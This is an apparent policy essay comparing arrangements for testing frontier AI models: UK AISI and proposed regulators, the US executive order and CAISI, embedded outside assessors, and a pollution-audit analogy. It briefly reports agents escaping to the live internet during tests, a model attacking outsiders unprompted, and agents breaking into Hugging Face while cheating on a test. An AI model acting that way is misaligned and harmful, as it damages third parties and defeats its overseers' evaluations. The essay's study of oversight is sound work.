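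An AI Security Board, advised by a scientific group, would set the thresholds and could order companies to shut down models. ControlAI would also ban certain capabilities, whatever a model's size. Developers could not build systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks or systems that escape their designated environments, and they could not let AI systems improve or develop other AI systems. Companies already do the last of these. In its letter to Burnham in November 2026, AISI said that AI companies were "now using AI to build their next models". The new regulator would therefore have to begin by ordering the companies whose cooperation AISI depends on to stop a practice that speeds up their work.

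ControlAI says its plan would fulfil a government promise to move AISI from an advisory role to a statutory one, although a statutory AISI could still be purely advisory.

A joint committee of MPs and peers has proposed a different kind of single regulator, which would cover the whole AI supply chain and all the ways AI might violate human rights, from biased decisions to misuse of personal data. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, wants it to "set policy, monitor performance" and have "the teeth to ensure enforcement", according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that the regulator's powers would include writing codes of practice and imposing sanctions. The business committee's plan leaves much of this role to ministers, who would decide how much risk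 is acceptable.

The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection, was less convinced of the need for new law. It told the joint committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. This is a reasonable argument against giving data protection to a new body, but it doesn't apply to tests for weapons or hacking capabilities, because no British regulator can currently test a model before release or prevent its release.

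### Whether power to compel improves access

Voluntary access has failed more than once. In 2024 the Commons science committee raised concerns about press reports that AISI could not get some models for testing before release, although companies had agreed to such testing at Bletchley Park. Access had evidently improved greatly by August 2026, but the following month AISI did not have access to Mythos 5.1. A legal right of access would at least let Parliament distinguish a company that broke the law from one that had never promised anything.

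A legal right could also make it easier for testers to be blunt. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). Saurous was talking about private auditors, but AISI also needs companies to invite it to see their next models. A company that controls access can also control what the public learns. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company used AI to keep AI safe. Byrne did not say why, and a redaction can protect security as well as a company's reputation.

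The argument against legal powers is that they would make companies more guarded. A statute can oblige a company to hand over a model, but testers need more than that to test it well. For Astra, AISI needed a version without the cyber classifiers, and the model's full chain of thought. When something looks odd, it also helps if the company's engineers tell testers what they have already tried, but company lawyers who fear a fine would discourage that. The law could list the forms of access required, but the list would soon be out of date because companies will keep changing how they build and protect their models.

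Australia may show whether governments can reduce this problem. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that frontier AI companies operating there would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents promptly, and it proposed a new AI safety regulator to enforce this. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee then recommended giving evaluators "employee-like access" to the companies' systems. The committee also proposed that when a company had to tell the authorities about possible unauthorised activity, regulators could not use that report to impose a penalty. They could still investigate independently and penalise the company on the evidence they found.

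Aviation has used a similar arrangement for decades. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. This encourages pilots to report mistakes without requiring them to. An AI law could sensibly protect companies only from punishment. If a company disclosed that its model was breaking into other people's computers, a regulator should be able to stop the model even if it couldn't fine the company.

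The strongest evidence that legal power is not enough comes from Anthropic's Mythos model. AISI tested it in April 2026, but the EU's AI Office did not, despite having the AI Act behind it. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Commission could not yet impose fines and Anthropic had not released the model to the public. But it illustrates a limit on any national law. The EU's rules apply when a developer puts a model on the European market, so a company that tests a model internally in California, or offers it only to American customers, can stay outside them.

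The British committee wants its safeguards to apply while companies are still developing their systems, but it acknowledges that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond Britain's legal reach. Google DeepMind, based in London, is an exception. A British regulator could threaten to shut the others out of the British market, but this would put less pressure on them than the same threat from the EU. The American government could also forbid what the British regulator demanded. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* reports that in July 2026, after American restrictions on new Anthropic and OpenAI models, MPs on the science committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for advanced AI. The Australian committee suggested that companies training models abroad could meet its requirements through the international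 network of institutes. This would reduce the need for every country to secure each company's cooperation separately, but only if the institute nearest the developer shared its findings.

The prediction that developers would turn hostile under a mandatory regime looks weaker now that OpenAI has asked for one. In September 2026 it called for mandatory safety requirements on the largest AI companies, with independent assessments and rules for when development should slow or stop. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* points out that rich companies can absorb the cost of expensive testing more easily than smaller rivals can. OpenAI's support may therefore be self-interested, and it may fade the first time a regulator delays one of its products. Still, having publicly asked for compulsory assessment, OpenAI would find it awkward to cut off testers for gaining legal powers.

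This evidence favours a law requiring companies to provide, at a minimum, notice of new models, a guaranteed period of access and truthful answers. Such a law would help most with reluctant companies, which voluntary agreements handle worst. It would not replace the extra help that willing companies now give AISI, and Parliament could lose some of that help by attaching a fine to every mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom's expert panel in California has recommended a shutdown power that would apply only when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, so cooperation would remain the norm.

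### Whether a separate regulator could find the experts

A separate regulator would need some technical specialists like AISI's. Even if AISI ran all the tests, the regulator's staff would have to understand the results well enough to order a company to stop a release and defend the order in court against the company's own experts. Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science committee in 2024, already worried that British regulators were "under-resourced compared to the finance that major developers can command". A regulator that mostly reads other people's test reports could not offer recruits the early access to new models that AISI has, and might end up hiring AISI's staff.

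The business committee's plan reduces this problem by letting the regulator require verification from others. The regulator could employ mainly lawyers, investigators and a small technical team, and leave most of the testing to AISI and outside assessors. Some duplication would also be useful, because a regulator that cannot question AISI's methods will simply enforce its conclusions. Merging the functions doesn't remove the shortage of skilled testers, since the EU's merged office also buys in expertise. Article 92 allows it to appoint outside experts, and in 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with evaluating AI risks.

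Deciding what AISI should tell the regulator is harder. If AISI passed on everything it learned, developers would treat the two bodies as one, and AISI would lose whatever trust it gains from having no power to punish. But if it could withhold any finding, AISI might know about a serious danger while the regulator, which had the power to stop it, did not. A workable rule would require AISI to report dangers above a published threshold and let it keep ordinary faults confidential while the company fixed them. Companies would then know before a test what would reach the regulator. This would preserve some of the benefit of separation, though less than supporters of the present arrangement would like.

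A merged body avoids this problem because its testers and enforcers can share files. It is also faster. But all its dealings with developers take place under threat of enforcement, including the early, uncertain conversations in which AISI now does much of its useful work.

According to a transcript published by UK Parliament, a government witness told a committee that "static forms of regulation" might not suit a fast-moving technology. This is a good argument against writing test methods or computing thresholds into an act. Parliament could put the duties and powers in the act and let ministers or the regulator update the technical details, as it does in many other fields.

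### Whether a merged body can admit that its test was wrong

An evaluation body will sometimes miss a danger or exaggerate one, and it needs to be able to admit this. That is easier for AISI because it doesn't certify models. AISI's second simulation of Astra was more realistic than its first and recorded attacks more often. If AISI had been a regulator and had cleared Astra based on the first simulation, the second would have cast doubt on that decision, so AISI's managers would have had a reason not to want a better test.

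Drug regulators have long faced this conflict. In the United States, a company runs clinical trials of a new drug and sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's doctors and statisticians analyse the data, and the same agency then decides whether the company may sell the drug. This gives the assessors real influence, since a company can't sell the drug until it has satisfied them. The EU splits the job between the European Medicines Agency, which assesses the drug and makes a recommendation, and the European Commission, which grants the licence.

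The painkiller Vioxx exposed the weakness of the American arrangement. The FDA approved it in 1999. A large trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking a different painkiller, and in 2002 the FDA added information about the risk to the drug's label. Merck, the manufacturer, withdrew the drug in 2004 after another trial confirmed the danger. David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, told the Senate that year that the division that approved a drug tended to regard it as its own child and to resist evidence against it. FDA managers disputed his account.

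The Institute of Medicine, an American scientific advisory body, examined the problem in 2006. It recommended that the FDA give its safety scientists joint authority with the approving office over safety decisions about drugs already on sale, but did not propose moving them to another agency. Congress gave the FDA stronger powers in 2007 to require new studies and changes to warnings. Vioxx shows why the people who cleared a product should not have sole charge of deciding whether to review its safety again. It doesn't prove that merged bodies can't correct themselves, because the FDA's difficulties had several causes, including weak powers after approval and pressure from review deadlines.

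The EU's scientific panel could do some of this work for the AI Office, since its members did not make the original decision and can send an alert. Britain would need something similar if it followed ControlAI's plan, and a scientific group that only advises the regulator's board would probably be too weak. The business committee's separate regulator would make independent retesting easier, because AISI would not have approved the models it retested. AISI would still feel some pressure not to admit that a test was flawed, because if a regulator had used the result to ban a model and the company had gone to court, the admission could lose the government the case. The committee's rule that material changes trigger a new assessment would help, because retests would then be routine and not an admission of failure. The rule should also apply when the testers improve their methods, since the Astra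 result changed after AISI built a better simulation.

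## The case for testing by security agencies under close executive direction

The British committee's plan and the EU's AI Act both rely on a published law to settle who may stop a model. The United States has no such law. In 2026 the Trump administration gave its security agencies the lead in judging how dangerous new models are as hacking tools, with the White House closely involved. When it wanted to hold a model back, it used powers it already had, whereas AISI can only try to persuade a company. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that the administration forced Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that it did this through an export control, which it later lifted.

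### Why the gravest tests might belong with security agencies

To find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon, a tester has to know whether the model's answers are right. Governments classify the right answers for nuclear weapons and for parts of biology and hacking, so a tester without a security clearance can't tell whether the model's instructions in these areas would work.

Secure facilities matter because a successful test of this kind leaves a working attack or recipe on the tester's computers. Developers frequently give the American testers models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, so these can be more dangerous than anything the public can use. A sealed network would also have prevented AISI's incident in July, when agents under test reached the live internet.

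Security agencies can also quickly get a finding to people who can act on it. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse run by the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. AI companies, banks and utilities use it to coordinate their search for software flaws, and a team of government and industry engineers decides which flaws to fix first. If a test showed that a model could break into a common banking system, an agency inside Gold Eagle would know whom to alert. But National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that the clearinghouse is separate from the government's process for testing models, so officials would still have to pass the finding from one to the other.

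The last argument is that testers who report to the White House might at least be heard there. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how little the Commerce Department's testing centre mattered when the administration restricted Mythos and Fable. The centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its director reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities, but the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that some people also think closeness to President Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

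These are good reasons to give testers clearances, secure rooms and direct access to decision-makers, but weaker reasons to put security agencies in charge, because a civilian body can have all three. AISI, for example, has long had close ties to GCHQ and the Prime Minister's office.

### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, a directive to federal agencies that a later president can revoke. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA intercepts foreign communications and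 helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, and CISA leads civilian cyber defence.

The three had to consult the White House and the Commerce Department on the design. The Director of the NSA makes the determination and consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and other defence officials, but not the Commerce Department.

The order also asked for a voluntary framework under which companies can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as banks or utilities that need time to repair their defences. The company and the government choose those partners together. The order sets no minimum period of access, so a company could offer three days and still be within its terms.

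The order says that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. It also creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a company could not use it to challenge an NSA decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order relies on existing funds. The paper warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out, if agencies define covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

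The order is also much narrower than the argument for security agencies. The case for classified testing is clearest for nuclear and biological weapons, but the new benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. The benchmark also measures what a model can do, whereas AISI's most worrying finding about Astra was about what the model did without being asked. A high hacking score would not have shown that Astra was willing to attack outsiders. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told AP that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

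The agencies finished the voluntary framework in August, but the White House had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month, but the Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

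### The civilian centre and its agreements with developers

The government already had a team that tested models before release. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, he told it to make voluntary agreements with developers. It would also lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security and work closely with the defence and intelligence agencies, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

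On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before release, assess them again afterwards and do related research. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson said that the centre's older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued in updated form, so it now had agreements with five leading developers. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. This total is not comparable with AISI's, which counts models, because a body can evaluate the same model several times.

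The agreements also supported testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other agencies could take part, and they regularly gave feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, the centre's group of government experts on AI and national security. A civilian body therefore already had agreements that let people with classified knowledge examine developers' models four weeks before the order.

The order doesn't mention the centre by name. On paper, the centre keeps its agreements and tests for a range of national security risks, while the NSA leads on the classified cyber benchmark, so their work overlaps on hacking. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times, cites unnamed sources who said some officials had complained that the order told a new group to do the centre's existing work. In March 2025, when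 job cuts threatened the centre, *On the US AI Safety Institute*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, had already argued against replacing it, because a government that closed the centre would soon have to rebuild the same capability elsewhere.

### The centre's record in 2026

The centre lost its first director of the year in April, when the White House asked Collin Burns to resign four days after he took the job. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that officials had realised he used to work for Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that some officials attributed the removal to the administration's feud with the company.

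Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him. The Journal's sources said White House officials told the centre in May to take down its announcement of the new agreements while they completed the executive order. In June, the sources said, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect. The centre kept testing, and in July it assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with AISI.

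Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns* reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason, but *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites a department official who indicated that the appointment had been interim from the start. Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent agency, NIST, became acting director and still held both jobs in November.

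The centre was also short of money. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that it could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. Transformer puts the 2026 figure at about $15 million because it counts half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. A bill to write the centre into law would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million.

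In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing. On 3 August, five Democratic senators also asked senior officials to explain how the administration was limiting access to models. They warned that a "black-box" process could drive customers to Chinese models and asked for a public framework set out in law.

By November the centre had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and has said he is banning the older term, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The new name is therefore poor evidence that the centre's work has changed.

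More importantly, AP reported on 8 November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Its sources were two former government officials who knew about the continuing conversations and spoke on condition of anonymity. AP didn't identify the office, and the White House didn't answer AP's specific questions. An informal arrangement may also leave no document to confirm it.

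The halt to publication is better established, because outsiders can see that the reports have stopped. Only the account of who ordered the halt and why depends on unnamed sources.

### Whether outsiders can check a secret standard

Developers and scientists can't judge how well the government measures danger unless they can see its methods. Outsiders know not to compare AISI's two results for Astra because they know AISI made the simulation more realistic between the two tests. With a classified benchmark, a jump in scores from one model to the next could look like a new danger when the agencies had only improved the test. Executive Order 14409 lets the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but doesn't require it.

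The secrecy also extends to how the government chooses its trusted partners. A bank that becomes one gets time to repair its systems before a dangerous model spreads, which its competitors may not get. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the government has published no selection criteria, so nobody can properly assess whether an organisation qualifies. It proposes that NIST publish the criteria.

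Defenders of secrecy can reply that a published test soon stops working. Public questions end up in companies' training data, so a high score may reflect memory more than skill. A company could also train a model to score just below the threshold. This justifies hiding the questions and perhaps the exact threshold, but the government could still describe in words what a covered model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, publicly defines "Critical" cyber capability without revealing the tests.

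### One agency sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists' main criticism is that the Director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the authority and expertise to catch a mistake. The federation would leave the final decision with the agencies but add federally funded research centres as assessors.

The order's wording is less clear than this criticism suggests. It directs the three agencies to "determine the threshold" for a covered model, but then assigns "such a determination" to the Director of the NSA. That could mean setting the threshold, judging each model against it, or both. The federation assumes both, which is a natural reading because the order names nobody else to make either decision. The NSA would still have to work with the Treasury and CISA on the benchmark. But all three answer to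 the same president, and neither the Treasury nor CISA is well placed to overrule the NSA on a classified question about hacking.

An unjustified designation would do limited harm under the order itself, since participation is voluntary and the review lasts at most 30 days. The NSA could do more damage by missing a dangerous model. If it did, the company would have no reason to complain, and outsiders would not know what the NSA had tested.

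The NSA would also have a conflict of interest in testing models' hacking abilities, because it hacks foreign networks itself. It reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, and told Microsoft only after losing control of the tool that exploited it. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017. The following month, the WannaCry attack used it to spread around the world, disrupting hospitals across England. An agency with an offensive mission might want to keep a model's best hacking method for its own use, whereas a purely defensive tester would ask the company to remove it.

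The NSA also has defensive duties and sometimes puts them first. In January 2020 it publicly announced a serious Windows flaw that it had reported to Microsoft. Its experience of attacking networks makes it a good judge of whether a model's attack would work. This is a strong argument for having the NSA run some of the tests, but not for letting it make the final decision on the threshold.

### Whether the White House would mute the findings

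Critics told AP that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. The centre has stopped publishing, but so far there is no public evidence that officials have altered its findings. If they had, outsiders would probably not know, because they no longer have published reports to compare with what developers say. According to Transformer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from the centre. The centre may have found nothing, or it may have reported its findings privately.

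Political pressure wouldn't always favour the companies. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of models, while Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more. A tester close to the White House might therefore feel pressure to play down a danger one month and exaggerate it the next, for example to justify an export control on a company the administration disliked.

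The best reply is that independence achieves little if nobody with power listens. In June the centre was formally more independent of the White House, and its tests seem to have had little effect on the decision about Mythos and Fable. It is unclear from AP's report whether a closer relationship has helped. By November the centre still had no permanent director, and AP reported that its allocation was $10 million a year. The firmest proposals for more money came from Congress, although Kratsios's support may help them pass. The arrangement was only weeks old, so it is too early to judge, but the White House could easily test its case by asking for a larger budget for the centre and letting it publish again.

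Legislation could protect the centre without moving it further from decision-makers. Obernolte's bill would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre. To protect the centre's findings as well, Congress would need to give it an explicit right to publish and specify the narrow grounds on which an official could delay a report.

### What secrecy protects and what the government could publish

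Some results should stay secret permanently. A corrected recipe for a biological weapon is as dangerous in a published government report as in a chatbot's answer, and a detailed account of what the testers know could reveal how an intelligence agency learned it. Developers also need the protection that the order promises for their source code and training methods.

Other secrets need to last only until someone has dealt with the danger. Security researchers commonly tell a company about a flaw and publish it later. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives companies 90 days to fix them. Government testers could do the same with weaknesses in a model's safeguards. A deadline would put some pressure on the company, unlike an indefinite promise of silence. Holding everything indefinitely is also risky because, as the Congressional Research Service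 notes, a government store of sensitive model details and cyber-threat data is a target for hackers.

Much of the rest could be public from the start. The government could name each model it tested, say how many days it had with the model and whether the developer had removed the safeguards, and state its broad conclusion and how sure it was. It might hesitate to confirm that a model is covered, because foreign spies would then know which one to steal, but companies already reveal as much, as OpenAI did with Astra and Anthropic with Mythos.

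The five senators asked for an unclassified response, with a classified annex if necessary. That form would suit test results too, and Congress could require it for every covered model, so that officials had to justify each omission to members who could read the annex. The voluntary framework should be even easier to release. Competing companies have to know its rules to follow them, so the rules can't be very sensitive, and the White House could publish them while keeping the benchmark classified.

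## The case for outside assessors overseen by government

In the arrangements described so far, government staff run most of the important tests. Some reformers would leave most testing to outside assessors, such as METR and Apollo Research. Government would accredit the assessors, direct them towards the risks it cares about and check their work.

The appeal of outside assessors is mostly practical. They can hire without civil service rules, concentrate on one kind of test and take on models that a government team has no time for. OpenAI's agreements with four assessors in November 2026 show how specialised they can be. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will look at whether models could covertly work against their developers, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest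 run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. The American government's testing centre, which has $10 million a year, would struggle to staff all four projects at once.

Outside assessors can also respond to incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR documented the attack with Redwood Research, another non-profit, and then began investigating Anthropic's incidents.

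There may not be enough assessors to cover many more models. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the field as "a handful of small third-party groups". METR partners with AISI and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office, so a government wanting a second opinion on METR's work would have few other groups to ask. Accreditation doesn't create skilled testers, although steady demand for their work might. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs a viable business model, and asked who was going to pay.

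### Who controls the assessor

The answer to that question differs a good deal between schemes. The Federation of American Scientists wants the US Defense Department to designate federally funded research centres as assessors. Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. In September 2026, California passed SB 813, which creates an official designation for qualified assessors, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun letting evaluators work inside their companies.

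| Scheme | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who sets the task | Who checks the assessor | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research centres (proposed) | Defense Department | Federal government | Federal agencies | The agencies that make the final decision | Those agencies |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | The act | No licensing body; the Attorney General enforces the act | Developer in full; state and public with redactions |
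| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an assessment | Developer, at market rates | Developer and assessor | State agency, which can suspend the assessor | Developer; the act doesn't require a copy for the state |
| California AB 1405 | Normally the company under audit | Normally the company under audit | The state law that the audit covers | State agency, which can strike the auditor off | Company under audit |
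| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR takes no fee; Anthropic supplies access and equipment | METR, within the agreed access | No public body | Anthropic; public with redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | METR takes no fee; OpenAI supplies access and computing | OpenAI and each assessor | No public body | OpenAI; public with redactions |

The research-centre proposal is the only one under which developers neither choose nor pay their assessors. Universities and non-profits run these centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, under long-term government contracts. The centres already have secure buildings and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't need developers' money. The federation wants them to provide an outside check on the classified process that Executive Order 14409 set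 up. Cleared officials would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services.

The centres would be less independent of the government. They would be checking the judgements of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, and that department would choose the centres and already pays them. A centre that found fault with the NSA's threshold would be criticising part of its own sponsor. The federation also admits that an extra assessor takes time and money, and time is short when the government's access to a model lasts at most 30 days.

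### Audits under state law

Illinois's act is the first American law to require large AI developers to undergo outside audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold.

The auditor mainly checks whether the company complied with the act, including the duty to follow a safety framework that the company wrote itself. A company with a lax framework could therefore pass while one with a stricter framework failed. The auditor could also make these checks without testing a model.

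The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, although the developer can stop it from taking notes or copies away. But the developer hires an auditor every year, and these rules don't stop it from choosing a more agreeable one next time, so an auditor may report favourably to keep the client.

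The act gives state officials limited information and enforcement power. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If they ask to see more, the developer can still redact trade secrets and security details. It must describe and justify what it removed, but officials may have to judge that justification without seeing the missing passages. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is not much for companies of this size.

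Under the chaptered text of California's SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations", but nobody has to hire one. A developer might still want to, because if someone sues it over harm from its AI, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The designated organisations must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and any changes in their funding. The act doesn't require them to report what they found in any particular model.

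From 2029, AB 1405 will allow only registered auditors to offer or conduct the audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Legislators weakened the bill's limits on auditors going to work for the companies they audit. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted version stops them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit.

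Together the two laws let California remove bad assessors but don't give it a reliable way to find them. The agency will have the assessors' own disclosures and any complaints it receives, but a company given a lenient report is unlikely to complain.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

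Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the more generous of the two so far. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees have desks at the company and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. They can't see customer data or privileged legal exchanges, and they generally can't see the models' architecture because METR also works for other developers. METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can insist on redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions went too far.

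UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Anthropic decides which tier each evaluator belongs in. Those in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's permission, while those at the bottom, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need its consent to publish.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. As thezvi recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not redact something merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what an employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Thezvi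 welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

The rule on conversations matters because staff often know where the problems are. OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC reports that OpenAI disputed this. Even if OpenAI is right, the remaining staff may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions.

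Outside assessors differ in whether they take payment from the companies they assess. Anthropic will pay Accenture, the consultancy it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter, saying that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, which removes the most obvious conflict, but it does accept access and tokens, the units in which developers meter the use of their models. Its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of tokens, which OpenAI gave it free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, carried by Senator Jerry McNerney's office. METR did the work with a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack, so OpenAI, the company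 under investigation, supplied both the evidence and the main tool for analysing it.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits the parallel isn't perfect. The difference is large, because METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation, while a bank examiner works for a public authority that can order the bank to change. The bank also can't remove the examiner.

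### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, gives direct evidence on how much this matters. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced yearly environmental audits for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

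The scheme had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to be recertified every two years and could audit a plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off those who filed inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

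Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. They randomly divided a provisional list of 633 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, then applied the same eligibility test to both groups. That left 473 plants, 233 under the new arrangement and 240 under the old one. The new arrangement changed four things:

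1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more for accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

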